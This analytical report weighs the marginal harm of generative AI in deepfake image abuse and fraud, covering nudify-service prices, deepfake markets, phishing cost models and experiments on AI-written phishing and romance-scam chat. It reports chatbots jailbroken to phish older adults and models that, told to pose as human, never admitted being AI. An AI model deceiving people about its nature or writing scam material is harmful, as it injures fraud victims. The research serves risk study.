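Harm can therefore keep growing even if every release passes review. Suppose a country has 1,000 victims a year and reviewers object only to increases above 10%. Ten releases follow, each adding 7%. The first adds 70 victims a year and the tenth adds 129, because each 7% is taken from a larger total. After ten releases there are 1,967 victims a year (1,000 × 1.07¹⁰), nearly twice as many as at the start. A limit of 70 extra victims per release would slow the growth, but the total would still reach 1,700.

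The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this layering of "minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that growth could be exponential if existing models serve as the baseline, and specifically rejects comparing an open-weight release with the previous one. *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can also pass review by taking smaller steps. An editor that adds 20% would fail a 10% limit, but three successive versions that each add about 6.3% would pass and reach the same total. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

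The premise that tools stay in use holds for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but is weaker for hosted models, which their developers can correct or retire. The premise that additions accumulate is more doubtful. Ten nearly identical image editors would serve mostly the same offenders, so the later ones would add far less than 7%. According to the post's own footnote, simple addition overstates the danger when either of two systems would have caused the same harm. For the additions to stay at 7%, each release has to reach new offenders or new victims, or make the harm worse, as when generators move from still pictures to video and then into a phone app.

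A baseline can move without letting harm gradually increase. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline changes with each generation of trains, but the rule allows no increase in danger. New trains also tend to replace old ones, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those already in circulation.

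The objection is a sound criticism of a rule for approving releases, but it does not show that the individual estimates are wrong. If analysts compare each release with the world just before it, the ten additions sum to exactly the 967 extra victims. The mistake is to look at each addition and never at the sum. Each addition may also be too small to detect. Where reported cases vary by 10% from year to year for other reasons, a 7% increase could easily go unnoticed.

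It is less certain that image abuse has grown this way. The release of Stable Diffusion may have brought one large increase, followed by smaller ones. If so, the greater danger is choosing a baseline after the large increase, which would hide most of the growth at once.

### Three replies and their weaknesses

One reply is to fix the baseline at a date. If analysts compared every release with the tools of, say, 2021, the whole increase of 967 victims would be visible by the tenth release. They would have to estimate how many victims there would be today, with current phones, platforms and reporting habits, if offenders had only the tools of 2021. Subtracting the number of victims in 2021 would be a before-and-after comparison, which would also count the effects of changes in phones, platforms and reporting. The estimate becomes harder every year because nobody can observe how offenders would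 use old tools on new platforms.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A baseline set at a fixed date also attributes to the newest tool the harm its predecessors added. Refusing the tenth release would prevent 129 cases a year, not the 967 that such a baseline attributes to it.

A cumulative budget avoids that confusion by limiting the total increase from all releases. If the budget in the example were 300 extra victims a year, reviewers would approve the first three releases, which bring the total to 1,225, and refuse the fourth, which would take it to 1,311. However, somebody would have to track the total across all developers and tell the public how many extra victims were acceptable. Early releases would also use up the budget, so a late developer with a fairly harmless editor might be refused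 because of what its competitors had published. If reviewers later found that they had underestimated the harm, they could not recall the open-weight models.

Tse and colleagues make a milder proposal, that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A developer that reviewed only its own releases would miss most of the total increase. *marginal risk is bs* suggests limiting the rate of increase, which has the same problem if the limit applies to each developer separately, because ten developers would together be allowed ten times the increase.

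One could also divide the 967 cases equally among ten developers. Each would get a share of about 97, so none could claim that its release did nothing. But the shares depend on the number of developers. If ten more published copies that harmed nobody new, each share would fall to about 48. Like Shapley values, these shares don't predict what withholding one tool would achieve.

None of the three is a substitute for comparing a tool with everything else available, because only that comparison shows what withholding the tool would prevent. A report can add a fixed-date estimate as a check on the total. For the tenth release, a reviewer would then see both 129 and 967 and know that the problem extended beyond this release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a compatible recommendation: developers should state which kind of baseline they use and prepare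 to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

### Do later defences belong in the comparison?

Defences also change after a tool appears. Platforms may build filters for fake nudes, and governments may require platforms to remove intimate images that victims report. In Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, analysts try to anticipate such reactions. How much a defence lowers the marginal harm, if at all, depends on whether it would have existed without the tool.

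Suppose fake intimate images spread online in 1,000 cases a year, and would spread in 400 if AI tools didn't exist. The marginal harm of AI is then 600 cases. Now suppose parliament passes a takedown duty that stops 30% of cases from spreading, which leaves 700. If parliament acted only because of AI, there would be no such duty in the world without AI tools, and the marginal harm falls to 300 cases (700 minus 400). But parliament might have passed the same law anyway, because former partners were sharing real photographs. The duty would then also reduce the 400 cases to 280, and the marginal harm would be 420. An analyst who cannot tell why the law passed should report both figures.

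A defence prompted by AI also takes money and time, which belong in the account along with its benefits. Platforms pay moderators and run detection software, and victims spend hours reporting copies of the same picture. If an analyst subtracts the harm that a filter prevents but ignores the money and time spent on it, the AI tool looks less harmful than it is. Offenders also adapt, so a filter that stops 30% of cases in its first year may stop a smaller share in its third.

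Defences that do not exist yet should not reduce an estimate unless there is evidence that they will work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several measures against harmful synthetic media, including public education, labels, automatic detection and legal liability, but finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-related harms. A developer who expects a future filter to limit the damage from an image editor can show the effect of that assumption by giving the estimate with and without the filter. The filter would not prevent any harm that happens before it is introduced.

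Some defences work much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. As Tse and colleagues explain, a hosted service can mark every picture it produces as AI-made, but someone running an open-weight model can leave the mark out or remove it, and a platform filter that relies on the marks will then miss the picture. Tse and colleagues also argue that open-weight models help defenders, who can inspect them and build protective tools from them. In their view, the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than offenders gain new capabilities.

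For this reason, Tse and colleagues make a society's ability to withstand harm part of the risk threshold, so the same model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. An image editor might add far fewer victims in a country where platforms remove fakes within hours than in one where nobody answers complaints. If the editor's weights are released openly, it becomes available in both countries on the same day, so an estimate of harm based only on the better-defended country would be too low.

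## What the older methods cost and what AI costs

Generative AI could lead to more offences by reducing the money or time they take, the need to learn a skill or hire somebody who has it, or the risk of arrest. It may reduce one of these and leave another unchanged. For instance, a customer of a nudify service does not have to learn how to make the image, but still has to find the site, pay it and send it a photograph of the victim.

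### What a fake nude costs

MrDeepFakes was the largest open site for sexual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media of real people) until it closed in May 2025. Visitors could request a custom video and receive offers from sellers. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports on 58 public posts that named a price, collected from the site in late 2023. Sellers asked $87.50 on average, and about a third of the quotes were for $100 or more. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video, ready in half an hour, but moderators warned buyers that anything under about $50 would look poor. One buyer supplied a few photographs of a person described as their partner and reported receiving the finished video within a week.

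Nearly all of this was AI face-swapping, so it shows what an earlier generation of AI cost. One thread includes a price for manual work. A moderator thought the scene in question was too complicated for AI and advised hiring a special-effects artist from film or television, who would need at least two weeks and charge $500 to $1,500 or more.

Sellers could charge these prices because a realistic face-swap took effort. Guides on the site recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face. The software was free but complicated, and it needed a powerful graphics card. Half of the threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were about technical problems, though beginners got help, usually within hours. Han and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which non-experts made deepfakes fairly easily, but the results were unrealistic, so skill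 was mainly needed to make good fakes.

Nudify services sell still images for far less. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these sites in July 2024. On the 19 automated sites, an image at the cheapest paid tier cost 31 cents on average, and prices ranged from 6 cents to $1. The other site charged $20 or more for each image, which human workers made with AI tools. Ding and colleagues estimate that making an image takes minutes. For ethical reasons, Gibson and colleagues did not generate any images, so they relied on the prices and features the sites advertised and did not test image quality.

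| Method | Price | Time | Skill and materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special effects by hand, one difficult scene | $500 to $1,500 or more (a moderator's estimate) | At least two weeks | A professional |
| Commissioned face-swap video, 2023 | $87.50 on average | Half an hour to about a week in the examples above | None for the buyer; software, hardware and many pictures for the seller |
| Image from an automated nudify service, 2024 | 31 cents on average | Minutes | One photograph |

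The $87.50 price is for a video and the 31-cent price is for a still image, and both were made with AI, so the nearly 300-fold difference doesn't show how much cheaper AI has made fakes. The $20 site is a closer comparison because it also sold still images. It charged about 65 times the automated average, but it is a single site. Its workers also used AI, so none of these prices shows the saving over Photoshop.

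A customer who wants only one picture may not be able to buy it for 31 cents. Four of the sites sold a single subscription, at an average of $16 a month. Eight sites offered free samples, but blurred or watermarked them. Somebody who wants a thousand pictures gains much more from the low unit price, since they would cost $310 at 31 cents each.

Finding a nudify service takes little effort. Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025) reports that an ordinary Google search led straight to pages recommending such sites, although the Apple and Google app stores seemed to have kept the apps out. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports over 200 nudify tools and more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes for customers.

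### Models of real people, ready to download

Nudify services charge by the image or by the month, whereas anyone who downloads a model already fine-tuned on a victim can make as many pictures as they like. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" on one popular model-sharing site, most of them small add-on files like those described earlier. Users downloaded the models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

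Some makers of these models needed as few as 20 pictures of their subject, far fewer than the thousands that the face-swap guides recommended. According to one tutorial, the training takes about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which in practice means a high-end gaming card. The average model had about 430 downloads, so even if its maker spent an hour on it, that is about eight seconds of work per download.

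Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, however, because someone who downloads a model may never use it, use it only for harmless pictures, or make hundreds of sexual images with it. Only 0.2% of the models were tagged "nude" and 14.5% "sexy", but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason not to advertise models for that purpose.

People who could not or would not train a model could pay for one. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests posted on the same site between October 2023 and January 2025, in which users offered a reward for an image or a model. The average reward across all adult requests was $6.00, not counting any private payments. Only 323 requests were for a real, identifiable person, and 24 of those were openly sexual. About 60% of all requests were for add-on files,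 so a few dollars often bought a reusable tool, whereas $87.50 had bought a single video.

In August 2024 the site banned paid requests for depictions of real people, though Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards. The site extended its stricter rules to everything it hosted in May 2025. The prices and download counts therefore reflect an earlier, more permissive period.

### The risk of being caught

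An offender who spends little on making a fake can still face prison. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI forgeries, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. In June 2026 the government used the law to seize the domain names of two deepfake sites, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The law covers publication, so it does little to deter somebody who makes a fake and keeps it private.

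The method also affects how many outsiders know about the offence. A commissioned forger sees who the target is. A nudify service receives the victim's photograph, and Gibson and colleagues could delete their account on only one of the 17 sites where they could open one. However, 17 of the 20 sites they studied accepted cryptocurrency, which may make a customer harder to trace. If the offender uses a downloaded model, nobody else needs to know until the offender shares the picture.

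In organised fraud, AI can hardly lower an individual offender's risk of being caught, because that risk is already tiny. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance baiting. Raids on compounds are a greater risk to the syndicates, and AI could reduce that risk by replacing workers who have to be housed there.

### When machine drafts are cheaper than writing by hand

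For text, much of the cost is labour. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models this cost for propaganda, and the same method works for scam messages. It compares the cost of having a person write every message by hand with the cost of having a person read machine drafts and keep only the usable ones.

Let w be the cost of writing one message by hand, r the cost of reviewing one draft, g the cost of generating it, and u the share of drafts that are usable. A reviewer has to read 1/u drafts on average to find a usable one, so each usable message costs:

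(r + g) / u

The machine saves money when this is less than w, which means when u is greater than (r + g) / w.

Suppose a propagandist pays staff $10 an hour. A writer produces ten posts an hour, at $1 each. A reviewer can read 40 drafts an hour, at 25 cents each, and generating each draft with an AI model costs one cent. Using the model then breaks even when 26% of its drafts are usable. If only 20% are usable, each usable post costs $1.30, which is more than writing one by hand. If 80% are usable, the cost falls to about 33 cents. Musser's own estimate of the break-even point is roughly 25%, so even a fairly unreliable model can be worth using, because reading a draft is much quicker than writing one.

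In this example, nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's. A post would still cost 31 cents if the model were free. Sending the drafts without reading them would save much more, but the bad ones would go out too. That may not matter to a propagandist with hundreds of fake accounts. A scammer who has spent weeks befriending somebody can lose the victim with one careless reply, so they have more reason to keep checking.

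The saving also depends on the type of scam message. When a syndicate sends the same "wrong number" text to 10,000 people, it pays for the writing once. If the text costs $1 to write, that is a hundredth of a cent per recipient, so using a model would save almost nothing, although it could translate the text or make each copy different.

AI can save more on a personalised email. Suppose researching and writing one by hand takes 15 minutes, or $2.50 of labour. Suppose also that an AI draft costs two cents to generate and takes three minutes, or 50 cents of labour, to review, and that 80% of drafts are usable. Each usable email then costs 65 cents. If one recipient in a hundred pays, the cost of finding a victim falls from $250 to $65.

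A scam that takes $200 from each victim would have lost $50 per victim when staff wrote the emails by hand, but would now earn $135 with AI. Somebody might start running it only because of AI. A scam that takes $5,000 per victim was already profitable, and the cheaper emails raise its profit by only about 4%. On these assumptions, cheaper writing matters most for small thefts from people who were previously unprofitable to target.

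### Herley's argument about wasted conversations

Sending emails costs a scammer very little, but answering the people who reply takes time, and most of them will never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats choosing whom to pursue as a classification problem. A target who pays is a true positive, and one who takes up the scammer's time without paying is a false positive. Too many false positives make the scam unprofitable. Herley shows that as potential victims become rarer in the population, the share of them a scammer can profitably attack falls sharply.

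This would explain why some scammers tell such absurd stories. Most people laugh at an email about a Nigerian fortune and delete it, so the few who reply are unusually likely to believe the rest. A more plausible email would bring in more replies and more people willing to pay, but Herley expected it to yield less profit, according to Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012).

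Automation could change this calculation. In an invented example, a scammer can send one of two emails to a large list, and everyone who pays loses $1,000.

| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who eventually pay | 15 | 10 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | –$5,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $1 | $14,000 | $9,900 |

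When human staff hold the conversations at $20 each, the plausible email loses money, so the scammer sends the outlandish one. If a chatbot holds them for $1 each, the plausible email becomes the better choice, and the number of victims rises from 10 to 15. The scammer would switch once a conversation cost less than about $5.56. The five extra victims are people the outlandish email used to put off, so they are probably more sceptical than the usual victims. The example assumes that the chatbot persuades people as well as the staff did.

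Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley's explanation rests on no data about which emails succeed. Perhaps inexperienced scammers send the absurd ones because they are cheap and familiar, while a few better-organised groups make more money with other stories. In that case a text generator would still help beginners, but by giving them a better story. Herley's point about wasted time holds either way, because anyone who pays staff to talk to strangers has a reason to drop the unpromising ones early.

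### Scam labour

According to Gressel and colleagues, operators in romance-baiting syndicates ask about a target's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, and the team then decides whether the person is worth weeks of work. If those weeks of conversation came to cost almost nothing, syndicates would have less reason to drop poorer or more doubtful targets.

In the Myanmar division mentioned earlier, roughly 260 people worked on first contact and trust-building, while about 40 handled management, laundering, technical work and the final extraction of money. Software that could take over the scripted conversations would therefore affect most of the jobs and could greatly reduce the staff needed.

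Insiders nevertheless told the researchers in 2024 and 2025 that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers, who are not paid a market wage, were still cheaper than access to a language model. The syndicates do have to house, feed and guard these workers and secure protection from local authorities. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to become more attractive as models get cheaper and police pressure grows. The insiders' price comparison may already be out of date.

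A language model would save little on two other parts of the business, which were already cheap before AI. Operators paid $70 to $100 for identities to use in their social media profiles, and one trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a fake investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

### Why a fall in cost does not fix the rise in harm

If a fake nude becomes 90% cheaper, the number of victims might double or hardly change, depending on how strongly offenders respond to cost. Economists measure this response as elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price.

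Elasticity can be very different at different prices. Suppose 100 people in a city would pay up to $100 for a fake nude of somebody they know, and another 1,000 would pay up to $5, where the dollar amounts include the trouble of getting the image. A fall in price from $90 to $20 does not add any buyers, because the 100 were already willing to pay and the 1,000 still are not. A fall from $20 to $1 brings in all 1,000. An analyst who saw only the first fall would conclude that offenders do not respond to price.

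ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a think tank's study of these tools and the people who request such images, found that a desire for control and power was more fundamental than sexual gratification, and that many users wanted to humiliate the target publicly. Someone determined to ruin a former partner may therefore not care whether an image costs $1 or $50.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that higher costs deter people. In May 2022, Google banned deepfake training on a service that gave people free use of powerful computers. Members of MrDeepFakes complained, and several found ways round the ban. Han and colleagues think such measures may deter people with less money or skill, but they did not measure how many gave up. Pressure on sellers has had limited effect so far. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reports that some nudify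 services have shut down but the industry as a whole has adapted.

Lower prices may also lead to more images without more victims. For $310, a buyer could get one picture each of a thousand women or a thousand pictures of one woman. Both cases are harmful, but counting only images would miss the difference in the number of victims.

In fraud, the number of completed scams may be limited by a stage that AI does not speed up. Suppose the junior staff of a romance-baiting syndicate win the trust of 40 victims a month, and the senior staff have time to extract money from 50. If a language model doubles the juniors' output to 80, completed scams rise only from 40 to 50, or by 25%, because the senior staff have no time for more. The syndicate could pick the 50 richest of the 80, though, so the average loss might rise as well. It could also train some of its juniors to do the senior work, which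 would ease the bottleneck after a few months.

Laundering can set a similar limit. If a syndicate can move only $2 million a month without losing it to banks or police, it gains little by stealing a third million. Platforms that close fake accounts and filters that block messages may also make it hard to reach victims. A countermeasure that tightens one of these limits could prevent more harm than one that makes writing messages slightly more expensive.

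### A trial that would measure skill directly

Prices are weak evidence of what a person with no experience could achieve alone. The most direct test of how much AI helps such a person is a randomised trial in which people attempt an offender's task for the first time, some with an AI tool and some without. Everyone has the same amount of time and may use the internet and ordinary software. Judges then rate the results without knowing who had the AI tool.

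In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. The result isn't evidence about fraud, where the work is mostly conversation, but fraud can be studied with the same design.

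Such a trial would need about 76 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% without AI to 40% with it. A trial of that size could easily miss a rise to 30%, which would be a large change if it held for every would-be offender in a country.

In a fraud trial, the measured effect of AI would depend heavily on what the control group was given. If that group had to invent a scam from nothing, AI would seem to add a lot, but some of that would be advice that workers in scam compounds already get from playbooks and managers. A trial should therefore give both groups a playbook if it is meant to represent syndicates, and give neither group one if it is meant to represent a lone beginner.

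Researchers cannot ethically let participants defraud strangers or make sexual images of people who have not agreed to it. In a fraud trial, participants could instead write to volunteers who have agreed to receive deceptive messages at some point. In an image trial, they could put a consenting adult into a convincing holiday photograph, which takes some of the same skills. Researchers should also record who gives up, because a skill barrier makes people give up.

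Researchers test a model's safeguards by sending it requests for help with fraud and counting how often it complies, as Mai and colleagues did in 2026. These tests have no control group, so they cannot show what the requester could have done without the model. A model might write every phishing email that researchers ask for and still provide no uplift, if equally good templates are easy to find online. The tests can also miss uplift, because a model that refuses every openly criminal request might still be very useful to a syndicate that only asks it to translate friendly messages.

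In their safeguard tests, Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. None of the models disclosed it in any session. A victim therefore cannot rely on such a model to reveal the scam, any more than they could rely on a human operator to do so.

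## Does AI-made material deceive people better?

Besides being cheaper to make, AI-made material may be more convincing, which would raise p, the share of attempts that succeed. Target experiments compare how many people fall for AI-made and human-made material. They usually measure something short of a crime, such as clicking a link or believing that a video is real. In image abuse, a finished fake already counts as a success, so whether viewers believe it affects the severity of the harm (s) but not p.

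### Phishing: AI against a template and an expert

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the researchers would record their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25 and sent each group a different kind of email.

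- *Generic.* The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and reworded it until email programs stopped blocking it. 12% of the group clicked the link.
- *Expert.* Specialists wrote one message for the whole group, offering students work on a research project. 54% clicked.
- *Fully automated.* An AI agent searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, from which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email. 54% clicked.
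- *AI plus human.* The process was the same, but a person could correct the profile or the text. 56% clicked.

AI multiplied the click rate by 4.5 compared with the generic email, but added nothing compared with the expert's email. The change in p therefore depends on what the offender would have sent without AI. A fraudster who would have copied a template gains 420 clicks per 1,000 emails, while a gang with a skilled writer gains no clicks but saves the writer's time. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand, while their tool produced one for about four cents. Hardly anybody would spend 34 minutes on each of 10,000 strangers, so the generic email is the more realistic baseline for mass fraud. The expert's email is the more realistic baseline for an attack on one company's finance director.

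Even the gain over the generic email may have little to do with AI. The expert's message was a single template sent to all 25 people in the group, and it did as well as the individual emails. A fraudster targeting students could therefore have reached 54% by writing one better message. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one message would do as well as individual emails with a large, varied audience, but they did not test this.

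The tie between AI and the expert is also imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly ±28 percentage points, so either could be much better than the other. The advantage over the generic email is too large to be luck. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a later journal version of these results. It covers the same 101 participants, so it is not a replication.

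### A larger experiment in which the expert won

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and its result was different. The researchers sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. About half had information about themselves online. For 3,310 of these, a chain of small open-weight models searched the web for the person's email address, summarised the results and wrote a personal email. For another 100, chosen at random, a senior security researcher did the same by hand, with five minutes to read and two to write. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset message from earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

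| Experiment | Generic, human | Generic, AI | Targeted, human | Targeted, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | Not tested | 54% | 54% (56% with human corrections) |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | 4.1% | 3.7% | 24.2% | 10.4% |

The percentages are click rates. For the study by Czybik and colleagues, they are clicks as a share of emails delivered. Their own headline figure for the targeted AI emails is 10.0% because they divided clicks by emails sent instead.

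In this experiment, the human expert did more than twice as well as the AI. Only 99 of the hand-written emails arrived, but even allowing for the small sample, the expert's true rate probably lies between 17% and 33%. AI and human writing performed about equally in the generic emails.

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. That figure is probably too high, because most of the people who received a generic email had no public information online and may differ in other ways, such as rarely using their accounts. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. About 7% clicked on the AI-written generic email and about 5% on the human-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.5 to 2 times as high as these rates.

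Differences between the two experiments could explain why AI matched the expert in 2024 but did worse in 2026. In the later experiment, the expert wrote a separate email to each person. The AI was also weaker, because the researchers used only models that an attacker could run privately, with at most 14 billion parameters. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. The researchers regard the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, but a model could beat a person who has seven minutes per email.

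The small models also made poor use of the information they found. Only 6.3% of people with the most public information clicked, compared with 12% to 13% of those with little or a moderate amount. Given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase and stray from the details that would have made the email seem personal. A fraudster using such models would therefore gain little from collecting more data about each victim.

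Earlier studies also had mixed results. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which had 112 participants, emails from GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, and emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%, according to Czybik and colleagues' summary. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a test on about 9,000 university employees, AI-written emails did as well as human-written ones and sometimes better. Together, the experiments suggest that AI can replace an ordinary phishing writer and sometimes a good one, but they offer little evidence that it deceives more people than a skilled person who writes to each target individually.

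### Older adults

Students and university staff are not typical fraud victims. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They got several chatbots to write the emails, sometimes by bypassing their safeguards, and sent each volunteer one to three of them. One email offered a free coffee at a charity event. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, and the click rate per email was 4.5%.

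Heiding and Lermen sent no human-written emails, so they measured p with AI but not without it. The 12% click rate for the generic email in the 2024 experiment is not a valid substitute for the missing number, because the recipients were students who received a different message. Their experiment does establish that chatbots available in 2025 would write emails that some older people fall for.

Meta's model wrote eight of the 12 emails that drew clicks, and none of the 33 from OpenAI's model drew any, but these results do not establish which chatbot writes the most dangerous emails. If all the models had been equally effective, a batch of 33 emails would still have drawn no clicks about one time in five.

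### A week of conversation

Unlike a phishing email, which has to work only once, a romance scam depends on keeping a victim's trust for weeks. After interviewing scam workers, Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do this. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat by text with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. Added software delayed its replies, inserted typing errors and gave it information from earlier conversations. The human partners had six hours of training, and they and the model followed an agenda drawn from real scam playbooks, without the romance.

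Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 to analyse. They reported more trust in the AI overall. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (a p-value of 0.007, unrelated to the p for success). The AI scored higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its lead on reliability was small enough that it could be due to chance.

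On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or roughly ten people against four. Since the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the strength of this result depends on how many of them installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, chance would produce it about 18% of the time. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

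The withdrawals also make the result less certain. Gressel and colleagues attribute them to lack of time or interest, but people who enjoyed the chats were presumably more likely to stay. Since participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, the 22 who remained may like it more than the original 32 did. Participants were also told to chat every day, which removed the early stage of a scam, when many targets stop replying.

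The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 can pass as human for a week and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person, but it doesn't show that AI would make romance scams two and a half times as successful. Experienced scammers might have done better than the AI. But they handle dozens of conversations at once, so a model that always replies warmly might instead beat them by more than it beat the university's staff.

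### Fake videos, headlines and crude edits

The best experiments on video concern politics. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with a professional actor and companies in the industry, then tested them in autumn 2020 on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through a news feed that might include an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, a fake audio recording or a written story. The video deceived 42%, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

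The experiment compares a deepfake with a false headline, which is about the easiest forgery a propagandist could make by hand. On these figures, the AI video was no more likely to be believed. The content of the fake mattered more. When the researchers asked the same people to pick out the fakes among eight clips, 89% correctly identified a fake video of Donald Trump resigning before the election, but only 21% identified one of Hillary Clinton criticising an opponent's tax plan.

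Later experiments had conflicting results on whether video works better than text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed invented scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice to 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged the politicians' reputations, but text alone did not. Dan measured reputation, whereas the 42% and 44% above are rates of belief. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports a test of homemade deepfakes on 443 people. The videos planted false memories of scandals and in some cases cut the stated intention to vote for a politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text. Whether video works better probably depends on the story and the outcome measured, so a single multiplier for p would be misleading.

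Besides writing a false headline, an editor can cut or slow down real footage to change its meaning, which researchers call a cheapfake, or put a false caption on an unaltered clip. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) compared a deepfake, a cheapfake and a falsely captioned clip in an online experiment with 802 people in Austria. All three made the same false claim about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Participants found neither the deepfake nor the cheapfake very credible, but both left them with a false belief. Only the deepfake also lowered their opinion of her. A fake can evidently do some damage without being convincing, which matters for intimate images.

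*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) tested political cheapfakes and deepfakes in two experiments and found that audiovisual form did not make disinformation more credible. According to Weikmann and colleagues, Hameleers's work found a cheapfake more credible than a deepfake. One likely reason is that a crude edit leaves most of the real footage intact, while a poor deepfake has visible flaws in the face or voice. If so, the result would no longer hold once deepfakes improve. Weikmann and colleagues also cite studies in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic videos.

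We can learn little from these experiments about how much AI improves on Photoshop in image abuse. None of them used sexual images, and seeing a fake nude of a classmate is different from judging a politician's record. The experiments are still a reason not to assume that more advanced forgery is always more believable than a simple trick.

### Cloned voices

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested in five experiments with 2,215 participants whether people could distinguish real political speeches from fabricated ones. The fabricated audio came from either a voice actor or the best speech-generating software of the time. People found the fakes with synthetic voices harder to recognise, so here, unlike in the tests of text against video, AI deceived people better than a human doing the same task.

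It is unclear how far these results apply to a call from a supposed grandson. Participants in these experiments were judging public figures, and a grandmother knows her grandson's voice much better than most voters know a politician's. But Groh and colleagues' participants knew they were judging authenticity, whereas the grandmother does not expect a forgery, hears the voice over the phone, and believes her grandson is in trouble.

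A trial closer to real fraud would recruit families who agree to receive a deceptive call at some point in the following months. Some would hear a clone of a relative's voice, and others would hear a human caller posing as the relative and blaming a cold or a bad line for sounding different. If the human callers deceived 20% of people and the clones deceived 30%, cloning would raise p by ten percentage points, even if the clones sounded exactly like the relatives.

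### What newer generators have changed

Many studies of deepfakes test whether people can tell AI-made material from real material, but this doesn't show whether AI deceives people better than older methods do. For example, if half of viewers mistake an AI portrait for a photograph, but half would also be fooled by a careful Photoshop composite, AI has not raised the chance of deception.

Such tests also need to measure how often people judge real material to be real. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes an experiment at Utah Valley University in which almost 60% of people who saw a deepfake called it real, while only 50% of viewers recognised the real videos as authentic. The participants had little ability to tell the two apart. General doubt could also do harm if it led people to ignore genuine warnings.

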